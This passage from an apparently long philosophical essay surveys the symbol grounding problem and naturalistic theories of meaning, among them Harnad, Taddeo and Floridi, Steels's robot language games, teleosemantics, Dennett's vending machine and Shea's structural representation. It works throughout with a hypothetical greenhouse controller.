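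### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted an account that also connected symbols to things. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he agrees with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough, and asks how their meaning could be intrinsic to a system "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He defines a symbol as an arbitrary token that the system combines with others according to explicit rules, which depend only on the tokens' shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad's target is narrower than Searle's, because Searle also meant his argument to apply to neural networks. Harnad thought networks could be part of the solution.

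Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If someone tried to learn Chinese as a second language from it, each definition would lead only to more unknown characters. They might still succeed, since people have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions by relying on their first language and their knowledge of what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and that a purely symbolic program faces that task.

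Defenders of symbolic AI usually argued that the symbols only had to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. A learner would hardly need the Chinese dictionary if every definition in it were already connected to the world in that way.

His own proposal builds symbols from the bottom up:

1. **Iconic representations.** When a horse stands in front of the system, the system forms an internal copy of the pattern that the horse casts on its sensors. By laying such copies over one another, it can judge whether two inputs are the same and how much they differ. This is enough to tell two horses apart, but not to recognise either as a horse. There are too many possible copies, and those of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys.
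2. **Categorical representations.** The system learns to filter the copies, keeping only the features that reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. Some of these detectors may be innate, but Harnad expects most to be learned, because evolution could not have anticipated every category we need.
3. **Names.** The system attaches an arbitrary symbol, such as "horse", to whatever sets off the detector.
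4. **Symbolic representations.** It combines names into descriptions. In Harnad's example, a system with detectors for horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes. It could then recognise its first zebra without ever having had a zebra detector.

In the greenhouse, the iconic representation could be a record of the current the equipment draws over an hour. A detector might learn to distinguish the heater from the lamp by the heater's steady high current, and z1 would name that category. The controller could then define z4 as "z1 without z2" and use it for the hours when the heater runs in the dark. This new name gets its referent from a description, as Lewis's "Jack the Ripper" does.

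Harnad relies on a causal connection to link each name to its category, and on the rules for combining names to turn them into a language. He doesn't claim that a copy or a detector has meaning by itself. He compares the copies to a camera image, which stands for something only if somebody interprets it, and he calls a set of detectors an inert taxonomy.

It also gives him a better answer to Searle than the robot reply does. The characters on Searle's slips are arbitrary, since any other shapes would have served as well. A copy of a sensor pattern is less arbitrary because it varies with the thing sensed, so a larger horse makes a larger pattern. This is true even of a modern camera that converts everything to numbers immediately. The numbers still depend on the light in a regular way, and the detectors would stop working if they didn't, so the conversion doesn't make them as arbitrary as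 the characters on the slips. Searle obscures this dependence by describing the camera's output only as the man inside the robot experiences it.

A more serious difficulty is determining what makes a detector right or wrong. When the heating element broke, it was unclear whether z1 misrepresented the heater or correctly represented the current. The same doubt arises if a learned detector responds to an electric kettle. A person could settle the question by labelling the data, but that would bring back the human help Harnad hoped to do without.

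### The zero-commitment test

Taddeo and Floridi turned this difficulty into a general test, the zero semantical commitment condition. It forbids both built-in meanings and meanings supplied from outside, so the machine must develop its own semantics by interacting with its environment and with other machines. Having symbols with the right referents is not enough, because an engineer could assign those referents with a lookup table.

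They applied the condition to eight proposals from the previous fifteen years and found that all failed. The last column below adds the looser reading of "without human help", under which people may build a machine and give it goals but may not tell it what its symbols stand for.

| Proposal | What Taddeo and Floridi object to | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks find the common features of sensor data and a symbolic system names the categories (Harnad's proposal) | Training with feedback, or built-in feature detectors | Permits it if nobody labels the data |
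| A machine groups its sensor data according to the task it has to perform | Criteria for the tasks, which the machine did not develop | Permits it |
| A machine learns by trial and error which actions reach its goals | Goals, rewards and punishments that the programmer sets | Permits it |
| A vision system recognises objects and links them to general knowledge | Descriptions that people select and examples that people sort | Forbids the sorted examples |
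| Two robots agree on names for the objects they see | A definition of "symbol" that presupposes an interpreter | Permits it |
| A robot treats the predicted outcome of an action as its meaning | The coordinate system in which the robot records its data | Permits it |
| Eight machines learn words from a ninth | The ninth machine's complete vocabulary | Forbids it |
| A robotic head called Kismet learns to ask for a green object | A trainer who supplies the word and shows the object | Forbids it |

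Harnad and his colleagues tested part of his theory by simulating a network with 49 input units for a simple retina, 6 input units for words and 5 hidden units. Using nine images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, they trained it first to sort the shapes, then to name them, and then to combine the names it had learned with new words, as in "square is symmetric". This connected the new words to shapes, although nobody had trained the network on pictures of symmetry. The simulation supports the idea that new words can be grounded through names that are already grounded. But the researchers supplied the correct categories and names, so it doesn't show how a machine could acquire its first ones.

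Kismet depends on people in much the same way. Its trainer says "green" while showing it a green object, then hides the object until the robot makes a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi compare this to uploading a lookup table. They add that Kismet has learned something more like a proper name than a word for a colour, because it cannot connect the sound with a class of green things.

The objection is much weaker against the predicting robot that Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen proposed in 1998. This robot measures its distance from an object at regular intervals and records the readings as a curve. If one reading is 2,000 millimetres and the next is 2,015, the robot and the object are moving apart. In a simulation of machines chasing and avoiding one another, 100 encounters produced six typical curves, with labels such as "chase", "contact" and "escape". The robot can predict how a new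 encounter will end by comparing it with the stored curves.

McDermott would have wanted to rename "escape" as C4, and rightly, because the machine has no notion of freedom or danger. But C4 would still predict that the distance will grow. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer supplied the axes on which the robot plots distance against time, which they count as a semantic resource. The axes seem more like a way of storing numbers, which their condition allows. The axes don't specify what the numbers measure. If a storage format counts as meaning from outside, it is hard to think of any computer that could meet the condition.

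### Taddeo and Floridi's own proposal

Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), described a machine that they believed would pass. They start from actions instead of perceptual categories. Whenever a robot acts, it enters some internal state, and that state can serve as the meaning of a symbol. Nobody has to choose the state, because the robot's own action produces it.

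Their imagined robot, FOTOC, contains two machines. The first steers the robot around a laboratory and detects light and dark. The second has no contact with the laboratory and receives only the first machine's states. When a new state arrives, the second machine picks an unused symbol, stores the two together, and uses the same symbol whenever a similar state arrives. If e is an interaction with the environment, f(e) is the resulting state of the first machine, and the symbol is:

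symbol = g(f(e))

The function g is coarse. FOTOC might use one symbol for left turns of 15 and 30 degrees, because its machinery can't distinguish the resulting states. This gives it a general term for turning left, though nobody defined the category.

Early versions of the robot would pair symbols with states inconsistently. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that a simple learning rule that strengthens connections with use could stabilise the pairings. If symbol 7 occurs with left turns slightly more often than symbol 12, each use makes it more likely to occur with the next left turn, until it always does. They also imagine the robots evolving in an environment with three kinds of predator. A robot that hides when it hears another's symbol for "hide" is more likely to survive, so a shared vocabulary could spread through the population. Taddeo and Floridi propose all of this as a design and report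 no experiment with it.

Taddeo and Floridi identify a symbol's meaning with the robot's internal state. This makes it easy for a symbol to have a meaning, but the symbol then refers to the robot's state rather than to anything in the world. Suppose dust covers FOTOC's light sensors at noon, so that the robot enters its "dark" state in a bright room. Using the symbol would be a mistake if it meant darkness, but because it means the internal state, the robot has used it correctly, and would do so however badly the sensors worked. A greenhouse controller built this way could name what happens inside it when it switches a relay, but it would need something more to refer to the heater.

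Their appeal to evolution is also hard to reconcile with their earlier paper, where they rejected a proposal to evolve meaning in simulated machines because a programmer would choose the environment and the formula that determines which machines survive. In the later paper, they say that no central formula is needed if each part of the environment rewards the machines in it. They then suppose that some parts reward exactly the learning rule the robots need. In any actual simulation, a programmer would have to set those rewards too. Critics have since argued that their proposal fails their own test.

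### Steels's language games

Starting in the 1990s, the AI researcher Luc Steels and his colleagues ran experiments in which physical robots invented words for the things around them. Vogt, who worked on some of the earliest experiments, describes two mobile robots that developed a vocabulary for objects they could detect, without anyone programming in the words or the categories.

The robots play a guessing game. Both look at the same scene, and one of them, the speaker, chooses an object. It finds a category that fits that object but nothing else in view, and says a word for that category, inventing one if necessary. The other robot, the hearer, has to work out which object the speaker chose. If it guesses wrong, the robots adjust their memories and play again.

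A simplified game with invented numbers shows how this can produce a shared word. Robots A and B look at three lamps, and both can measure a lamp's height and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Lamp | Height | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Robot A chooses the right-hand lamp. It divides the height scale in half and finds that only this lamp is in the upper half. It has no word for this category, so it makes up "wabo". Robot B has never heard the word, so it has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. If it picks the wrong lamp, A points to the right one, and B looks for a category of its own that fits only that lamp. B might choose the upper half of the *brightness* scale and store "wabo" as the word for it. Whenever A says "wabo" in front of these lamps again, B will pick the right one.

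Perhaps B had already invented its own word, "tiku", for the same category. In some versions of the game, each robot scores its words. If both of B's words start at 0.5, and a successful game adds 0.1 to the word used and subtracts 0.1 from its rivals, then one success with "wabo" leaves "wabo" at 0.6 and "tiku" at 0.4. B will therefore say "wabo" when its turn comes to speak. In a larger population, the same process tends to eliminate all but one of the words for a thing.

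A and B now use the same word for different categories, and neither can inspect the other's categories. This causes no trouble until they meet a lamp that is tall but dim. A calls it "wabo" and B looks for something bright, so the game fails. B then has a reason to try height instead. This is one way talking can change the categories as well as the names. In work on colour, Steels argues that agents need constraints from communication, among other constraints, to develop shared categories.

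In a much larger experiment, software agents took turns looking through pairs of cameras at coloured shapes. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) presents it as a study of the origins of words and meanings. Members of the public could also join in and influence the vocabulary, so it included some human words.

In 2008, Steels declared that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. His evidence was that robots which started with no shared words improved at these games. This is good evidence that two machines can come to use a word for the same objects without a person choosing the word. It also shows that one machine can learn what another's symbol stands for, at least well enough to find the lamp. Rapaport's Oscar was in the same position with Cassie's word "round".

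Taddeo and Floridi had already objected that the guessing game explains how robots *share* grounded symbols, not how the symbols become grounded. They remark that having more people learn Chinese from the same Chinese dictionary wouldn't help any of them. The comparison is unfair to the robots, which can see the lamps. But the objection is right that the connection with the lamps comes from somewhere other than agreement. Each robot makes it at an earlier stage by sorting its own sensor data, which it could do alone. Vogt also acknowledged that he was assuming the robots used their symbols meaningfully. Whether Steels solved the problem therefore depends on whether sorting and acting on sensor data in this way is enough for reference, and that can't be established by successful games, however many the robots play.

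### What the designers still supplied

Steels and his colleagues let the robots form their own words and category boundaries, but they chose the sensors and the quantities that the robots computed from the sensor readings. A robot that measured only height could never have a word for bright lamps. They also chose surroundings in which objects were easy to tell apart.

The rules of the game help the robots even more by requiring them to take turns, talk about one object at a time and treat a word as a name for it. A robot in the guessing game therefore doesn't have to consider that the speaker may be suggesting a hunt, as a human linguist who hears "gavagai" does. The designers also defined success and decided how the robots should change their memories after each game.

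Under the looser reading, programmers may supply rules and success signals, because these don't tell a robot that "wabo" means a tall lamp. Under the strict reading, the success signal alone disqualifies the robot, because Taddeo and Floridi reject rewards that a programmer sets.

A causal model could get its feedback from the world instead of from another robot. If the greenhouse controller predicts that the heater will make the air hot 82% of the time, and thermometer readings show that it does so only half the time, the mismatch is evidence that the model is wrong. But a person still has to build the controller so that a failed prediction changes the model, and a strict critic could call this another success signal.

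### Would any animal pass?

Animals also have built-in success signals, such as the taste of food, and the strict condition already seemed to rule out their inborn edge detectors. A newly hatched chick raises the same doubt about the condition. It pecks at small, grain-like spots, so it seems to hatch with something like a grain detector, yet hardly anyone thinks its internal states need a human to interpret them.

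Taddeo and Floridi's discussion of Kismet offers a reply. They accept that we may assume an inborn readiness for language when we explain how children learn to speak, but not when we explain how a machine does, because the question is how a machine could come to have meanings at all. On this view, the condition rules out any explanation of where meaning comes from that puts meaning in at the start. An explanation of the chick's detector can meet this condition, since the detector evolved without anyone who understood what grain was, but an explanation of the robot's detector can't, because an engineer who knew what it should detect put it there.

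This makes the condition more reasonable, but it also changes what failing it means. An engineer could copy the chick's grain detector, connection by connection, and install it in a robot that runs on grain. The robot would peck at the same things as the chick and run down if it pecked at gravel. Taddeo and Floridi are right that the engineer's knowledge of grain can't explain how meaning first arose in the world. But the detector could still have meaning for the robot, not only for the engineer. If, as theories based on selection hold, a detector gets its meaning from its past success at finding grain, the robot could acquire that history without further help from the engineer.

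## Theories of meaning that need no interpreter (1981–2020)

In the 1980s, several philosophers developed theories in which an internal state can refer to something because of its causes, its uses or its history, whether or not anyone interprets it. They mostly wanted to explain human and animal minds. But the theories also apply to machines unless we add a reason to exclude them, so we can use them to work out what, if anything, the greenhouse controller's z1 refers to.

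Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) started from the information one event carries about another, as smoke does about fire. In a later version of his definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state R *indicates* a condition C if C holds and the probability of C, given R, is 1, as long as background conditions such as the wiring stay the same. His original definition also mentioned what the receiver already knows, but explaining meaning in terms of knowledge is circular.

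If z1 is 1 only when the heater is on, then z1 being 1 indicates that the heater is on. This is true even if nobody has ever looked at z1.

### False alarms

Indication can't fully explain reference, because a state can't indicate something false. Suppose the heater is on for 300 hours out of 1,000, and in 20 of the other hours somebody boils a kettle whose current the controller can't tell from the heater's. Then z1 is 1 for 320 hours. The probability that the heater is on when z1 is 1 is 300/320, or about 0.94, so z1 no longer indicates the heater. But the probability that the heater *or the kettle* is on is 1. If z1 refers to whatever it indicates, it refers to heater-or-kettle, and the controller made no mistakes in those 20 hours.

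Lowering the required probability to 0.9 would let z1 indicate the heater again. It would still indicate heater-or-kettle, though, and more reliably.

Human thoughts would have the same problem. If Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, her thought would mean "a cat or a small fox", so it would be true. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because every false trigger becomes one more thing the state means.

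We could say that z1 refers only to what activates it in good conditions, but then we have to explain what makes conditions good without assuming that z1 refers to the heater. For example, an hour without kettles offers better conditions only if z1 is supposed to detect heaters alone, rather than anything that is a heater or a kettle.

### Which link in the chain?

Even a detector with no false alarms presents a difficulty. Say that the controller watches the heater through a camera. The switch closes, current flows, the heating element glows, some pixels brighten, and z1 becomes 1. As long as everything works, z1 indicates the switch, the current, the heater and the pixels equally well. Only faults separate them:

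| What happens | Switch | Current | Heater | Pixels | z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wire breaks | On | Off | Cold | Dark | 0 |
| The element fails but the heater's fan keeps running | On | On | Cold | Dark | 0 |
| A leaf covers the lens | On | On | Hot | Dark | 0 |
| Someone hangs a red lantern by the heater | Off | Off | Cold | Bright | 1 |

In every row, z1 agrees with the pixels. Symbols generally track nearer causes more reliably than distant ones, because each further link in the causal chain can fail. A theory that picks the most reliable correlate will therefore tend to make z1 refer to the pixels, and z1 will hardly ever misrepresent them.

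Dretske's own example was a marine bacterium that can't tolerate oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters is also downwards, into mud with almost no oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. That looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but we could also say that the magnets correctly indicated the local magnetic field, which was unusual.

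In 1986, Dretske proposed that a creature can represent the distant thing if it can learn new ways of detecting it. Suppose the controller has a current meter and a thermometer next to the heater, in addition to its camera. Each of these three sensors is wrong in 40 hours out of 1,000, and no two are ever wrong at the same time. One version of the controller sets z1 using the camera alone, while another uses the majority reading of the three sensors.

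| What we compare z1 with | Hours of agreement, camera only | Hours of agreement, majority |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | 960 | 1,000 |
| Camera | 1,000 | 960 |
| Current meter | 920 | 960 |
| Thermometer | 920 | 960 |

In the majority version, z1 follows the heater more closely than it follows any single sensor. However, it also matches the condition "at least two sensors report heat" in all 1,000 hours, so a sceptic could say that z1 refers to that condition. Dretske answered that a system that can keep learning has no fixed list of sensor conditions. Next month it might learn to recognise the sound of the heater's fan, and z1 would then depend on four sensors instead of three. Philosophers still dispute whether this answer solves the problem. It also seems to rule out inborn detectors, such as the chick's for grain, and Dretske appears to have later dropped learning as a general requirement.

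### What a state is for

Dretske's other repair was to say that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions. A damaged pineal gland may secrete no melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function. If z1 has the function of indicating the heater, a kettle that sets it off causes an error.

If we want meaning that doesn't depend on people, the function can't come from a person's intentions, so most philosophers in this tradition look for it in history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts left descendants, so pumping is the heart's function. Learning can similarly select responses within one lifetime, keeping some and discarding others. Teleosemantics is the view that a state refers to what evolution or learning selected it to track. Its best-known early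 defenders are Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Dretske. Dretske argued in 1988 that learning is necessary for the kind of meaning that can explain behaviour.

Selection also explains why reference runs in only one direction. The controller's learning adjusted z1 to follow the heater, not the other way around. Information doesn't explain the direction, because the heater carries exactly as much information about z1 as z1 does about the heater.

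Millikan and Papineau emphasize how a system uses its states. In Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the other beavers dive for cover. To find out what the slap means, we look at past occasions when diving helped beavers survive and ask what had to be true for it to help. There had to be danger at that place and time, so that is what the slap means. It would still mean this if most slaps were false alarms, as long as enough of them were not.

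In the greenhouse, the producer is whatever sets z1, and the consumer might be a routine that closes the vents when z1 is 1. Suppose the controller learned this routine by trial and error because it kept the plants warm on cold nights. Closing the vents helped because it kept in the heater's warmth. Bright pixels, a closed switch or a current that fails to heat the element would not have supplied that warmth. On this account, z1 refers to the heater, and a red lantern that makes z1 equal to 1 causes a mistake.

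The account also excludes the pump in the next town, which matches the model perfectly but never helped keep a plant alive. It needs no gardener to interpret z1, but it does depend on what happened in the past.

### The frog and the fly

The standard test case for teleosemantics is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Usually these are flies, but the frog will also swallow lead pellets thrown past it. We could say that the brain state that triggers the snap means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". If it means "small, dark, moving thing", a frog that eats a pellet has made no mistake.

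For Millikan, the state means that there is frog food at that place and time, because only food explains how snapping helped the frog's ancestors. Critics object that by this reasoning the state should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", since neither an infected fly nor a fly with a hungry crow beside it would have helped. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes pick up no information about infections or crows, so they can't have the function of reporting them.

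Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu is harder to answer. These imaginary animals can't see colour until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. Those with the mutation enjoy seeing red, and climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the brain state means "no snorf here", although "red" is the more natural reading and the kimu may know nothing about snorf.

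Karen Neander avoids this result by appealing to causes. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes her theory as saying that a simple perceptual state refers to F if it has the function of being *caused* by F. The usual rival requires only the function of varying together with F. The kimu's state is caused by red things rather than by danger-free hilltops. But this brings back the question of which link in the causal chain the function concerns.

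Fodor pressed the whole difficulty in 1990. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen replies and reports a consensus that none is convincing. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no existing theory of this type gives meanings as precise as those we attribute to thoughts.

For the greenhouse, the remaining candidates are "the heater is on", "something is warming the air" and perhaps "there is a glow in that corner". This is a much smaller range than structure alone allowed, and every candidate concerns the right greenhouse rather than a stone or a pump. The remaining vagueness is tolerable if the question is only whether z1 refers to anything in its surroundings, but it leaves open exactly what z1 refers to.

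### A duplicate with no past

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the mud into a perfect copy of a living person. The copy, Swampman, walks to the person's house, greets the family and asks what is for dinner. Teleosemantics implies that his thoughts are about nothing, because he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes people who consider this reason enough to reject the theory, since Swampman reacts as a person would, for example by laughing when tickled.

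Defenders can reply that they are explaining what reference is, much as chemists explain what water is, and that first reactions to far-fetched cases are poor evidence about either. Swampman's states may also soon gain meaning. If learning from feedback can create functions, his states will start to acquire them as soon as he begins to learn this way.

The counterpart of Swampman would be a memory chip that a power surge happened to fill with exactly the values of a trained controller. Its z1 would follow the heater and support correct predictions from the first minute, yet it would refer to nothing. Anyone who thinks a present causal link is enough for reference will find this implausible. An engineer who copies a trained controller's memory onto new hardware doesn't create a Swampman, because the copied values result from the original's training.

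Fodor wanted an account of error that doesn't depend on history. When somebody mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse", he argued, the cow can cause the word only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows never did. We could apply this to the controller by asking whether better sensors might stop z1 from responding to kettles without breaking its connection to the heater. But this assumes that better sensors make z1 a better detector of the same thing. If z1 had meant heater-or-kettle, the change would have made z1 a worse detector.

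### A coin detector goes to Panama

The difference between machines and people seems greatest when somebody designed the machine for a purpose. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) examines this with a vending machine that accepts US quarters. An object of the right size and weight puts the machine into a state that Dennett calls Q. If the object is a worthless metal disc, we say that the machine made a mistake, but it seems to be a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

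For years, US mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as US quarters, so the machine can't tell the two apart. In the United States, a balboa that triggers Q is a fake. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama without changing anything inside it. If the local soft-drink company chose it because it accepts balboas, then for Dennett the first balboa it accepts is already a success, and a US quarter is now the fake. If it arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use.

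So once other people select the machine for a new job, Q gets its meaning from them and not from the machine's original makers. Fodor, Searle and others would accept this for a vending machine, because they think such a machine has no meaning of its own. In their view, human thoughts are different in kind and mean what they mean whatever anyone does with us.

Dennett replies with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you put it inside a giant robot that finds energy, avoids danger, makes plans and bargains with other robots. Over the centuries, the robot may take up projects you never imagined, and another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you. Dennett argues that if the robot has only borrowed meaning because you built it to serve your interests, then so do we. He follows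 Richard Dawkins in describing organisms as machines that preserve genes, and genes are no more able to mean things than vending machines are.

This is a good argument against the view that a system with a designer cannot have intrinsic meaning. But it uses "derived" too broadly, because natural selection is not someone who designs, uses or interprets our states. If selection gave those states their functions, their meaning is intrinsic even though it has an evolutionary history.

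Dennett also concludes, more radically, that when a state's function is unclear, there is no hidden fact about what it means. In one example, people use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes. The gas is methane, but they know no chemistry and have never encountered a similar gas. If we show them acetylene and they call it "glug", Dennett sees nothing in their past that could decide, for them or for us, whether they are wrong. Saul Kripke, by contrast, has expressed sympathy for the view that each of us knows directly what we mean by a word such as "plus".

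Dretske took a position between the two. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original meaning by learning, although it couldn't have any when it was first made. Dennett answered that if learning can give meaning to one creature's states, evolution can do the same for inborn states over many generations. Dennett also agreed with Fodor that no sharp line separates the period when a state is acquiring its meaning from the period when it can be wrong.

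Dretske's distinction still matters for the greenhouse controller. The vending machine would go on accepting balboas whether or not they paid for anything, and only people could select it for a new use. If someone moved the greenhouse controller to the pumping station, a learning rule could do the selecting, keeping some connections because they helped the controller predict the pressure correctly. At some point, z1 would be about the pump. We couldn't name the day, but the change would still be real, as it is when a child becomes an adult.

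### Who interprets the optimiser?

A participant in a discussion of teleosemantics on the web forum LessWrong raised a different worry. If a symbol refers to whatever someone optimised it to reflect, we first need to know what that person was trying to do. That depends on what the person's own thoughts mean, so we still have to explain meaning.

The obvious reply is that not all optimisers have thoughts. We can explain why evolution favoured frogs that caught flies without assuming that evolution wanted anything. We can explain a learning rule that strengthens connections when they reduce prediction error in the same way. Both explanations require us to know which variations occurred, which survived and why, but these are causal questions.

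To test whether the engineer's intentions fix the meaning of z1, suppose she wrote the learning rule believing that the thermometer was in a fish pond, when it was actually in the greenhouse. Her controller would still keep whatever helped it predict the greenhouse's temperature, so her belief would not explain why z1 follows the heater.

If the engineer instead programs z1 by hand to switch on with the heater, and the controller never learns, then the only selection is her own choice and the worry about regress applies fully. Teleosemantics can therefore explain a symbol's meaning without appeal to the engineer's intentions more easily when the symbol is learned than when it is programmed, even if the two symbols behave identically.

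### Structure that a system uses

These theories are mostly about single states, but a causal model also contains relations, such as the one between z1 and z3, which presumably help determine what the symbols refer to. But as Newman pointed out, a match between two sets of relations is easy to find, so a theory that relies on structure needs a criterion for which matches count.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a structural correspondence between a relation V on internal items and a relation H on things in the world. It exists if there is a function f from the items to the things such that, for every pair of items i and j:

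V(i, j) ⇔ H(f(i), f(j))

Such matches are too cheap to create meaning by themselves, so Shea proposes that a correspondence matters only when a system exploits it, which requires three things:

- The system's processing is sensitive to V, and treats it in the same way wherever it occurs.
- H and the things it relates are significant for the system's tasks.
- The match between V and H directly explains how the system succeeds at those tasks.

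For Shea, a "task" is something that the system achieves in a range of circumstances. It must also result from evolution, learning from feedback, or deliberate design, or contribute to the organism's own survival.

His main example is the map in a rat's brain. Neurons called place cells each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat is resting, cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so activity runs through the cells in the order of a possible route. Evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. If a rat picks the shortest sequence that leads to food, it also picks a short path, but only because cells that activate one another stand for places that are close together. The relation between the cells therefore represents closeness.

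Vervet monkeys provide a contrast. They have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches this order. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other two. The relation plays no part in what the monkey does, so Shea concludes that the relation represents nothing.

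The greenhouse controller can meet all three conditions. To warm the greenhouse with only one device, it looks up which variable has the greater effect on z3, finds that it is z1, and runs the heater. If the numbers for z1 and z2 were swapped, it would run the lamp, and the greenhouse would be hot 55% of the time instead of 82%. The controller's success depends on its arrows matching the real causes.

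A controller that only followed a list of instructions, such as "at dusk, run the heater", might do equally well on most evenings. But it wouldn't use any relation among its variables, so its success would be no reason to say that the variables represent causes.

The conditions rule out the stone because the arbitrary piles of hours don't matter to anything the controller does. They also rule out the pumping station because, although its structure matches, the match doesn't explain why the tomatoes survived.

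There is some evidence that people use causal structure in this way. Quentin Huys and colleagues had volunteers move between six boxes by making three to five left-or-right choices. Each move earned or cost money, and the volunteers never saw a plan of the boxes. They learned to think several moves ahead, but tended to stop considering any sequence that began with a large loss. In one case, they ignored a route that started by losing 70 pence and ended 50 pence ahead. Shea suggests that the order of their brain states may represent the order in which one box leads to another, but he presents this only as a possibility because researchers know little about those states.

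His theory doesn't make structure sufficient by itself. In most of his cases, correlation determines which things the items stand for, and the correspondence determines which relation they represent. Each place cell stands for its place because it fires there. Correlation would help in the same way when the heater and the lamp have equal probabilities and effects. The model alone can't distinguish them, but z1 responds to the heater and z2 responds to the lamp.

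Once some items have their reference, structure can give others theirs, as with Lewis's "Jack the Ripper". A new place cell that never fired in response to any location could still stand for one because of its connections to other place cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a village between two named towns.

Shea argues that the correspondence is not just a complicated kind of correlation, because a match can be useful even if it arose by accident. Brain activity sometimes runs through a repeating cycle of steps. If one such cycle happened to have ten steps in the same proportions as the ten stages of a plant's life, an animal could learn to use it to track the plant's stages, even though plants had played no part in producing the cycle.

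Artiga (2026) doubts that structural representation, on any interpretation, can play the theoretical role that people now expect of it. Shea's solution also inherits problems from teleosemantics. Its conditions depend on tasks, so Swampman's map of the town represents nothing on his first walk, and it may be unclear exactly which relation explains a success. The conditions do answer the objection that correspondences are too easy to find, because hardly any of the countless available ones will meet them. But they require a history and a use as well as a structure, which gives up the claim that structure is enough.

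### Measuring what a variable tracks

Stuart Armstrong also gave an empirical answer to the "gavagai" puzzle. He thinks people have spent too long on the theory of how symbols could be grounded. His *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018) proposes a simple test. An internal variable X is a symbol for an outside variable x, in a given set of environments, if knowing X lets you predict x well in those environments. You could measure this by how much uncertainty about x remains once you know X.

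The set of environments is essential. If you train a network to distinguish black cats from white dogs, its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well. Which of the two it means is undetermined until you show the network a white cat or a black dog.

Armstrong's best illustration happens to take place in a greenhouse. We want to know whether there is a person inside, and we have several ways to find out:

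| Detector | What can fool it |
|---|---|
| An alarm on the door | A burglar who uses the window, or wind that blows the door open |
| A heat-sensitive camera | Paint on the lens, or a bear |
| A guard who looks in regularly | A clever and determined intruder |
| A rich, resourceful person who does nothing but watch for intruders | A much cleverer intruder |
| A superintelligent robot doing the same job | Only very strange or complicated circumstances |

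Each detector generally works in a wider range of environments than the ones above it, but a burglar might, for example, paint over the camera's lens and then set off the alarm by using the door. No detector works in every environment. The door alarm works much better as a detector of breaks in the door's electrical circuit, so Armstrong says that if it means anything, it means something closer to "the circuit is broken".

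This turns the problem of distance into a question of degree. When the leaf covers the lens, the camera-only z1 follows the pixels, while the majority version keeps following the heater. A controller that models its own sensors could do better still, because if it worked out that a lantern was making the camera unreliable, it could ignore the camera until the lantern was gone. Learning causes can therefore help a system keep track of distant things by letting it recognise when the causal chain between it and them has broken.

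As a definition of reference, though, the test is too broad. Tree rings predict past rainfall very well in most forests, but they aren't symbols for anything. Armstrong's test is better suited to an observer who already has reason to think z1 is a symbol and wants to know what it stands for.

Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, approaches the observer's task by imagining an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. It contains a vast amount of information about the world, but it is useless to us. If we found a short text in both Linear A and English, we could translate the whole encyclopaedia. Some key might also turn a book of random symbols of the same length into a true description of the world, but that key would have to contain nearly all the information itself.

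This gives a rough measure of how much an interpreter contributes. The gardener needs only three labels to read the controller's model, however many predictions it makes, but she would need a list assigning each of 1,000 hours to the right pile to read the same model as a description of a stone on a beach. In Armstrong's story, the short key works because the encyclopaedia's author and its reader already have symbols for the same world. The key's small size is good evidence that the controller's structure came from the greenhouse, but it doesn't show that z1 refers because of that structure.

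### A greenhouse inside a computer

Suppose an engineer trains the controller in a simulated greenhouse, on a computer connected to nothing else. The program keeps a number, h, that is 1 whenever the simulated heater is on. The controller learns a variable, z1, that follows h, which helps it keep the simulated plants alive. On the theories above, z1 can refer to something, because it carries information about h and learning kept it for that reason. But h is part of the computer's memory, and no real heater has ever affected z1 or contributed to its success. Someone else could use the same program to simulate the pumping station, so h stands for a heater only because people interpret it that way.

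If the program only runs the model of z1, z2 and z3 forwards, with no separate environment, there is nothing for z1 to follow and no task at which it could fail. Under these theories, z1 then refers to nothing.

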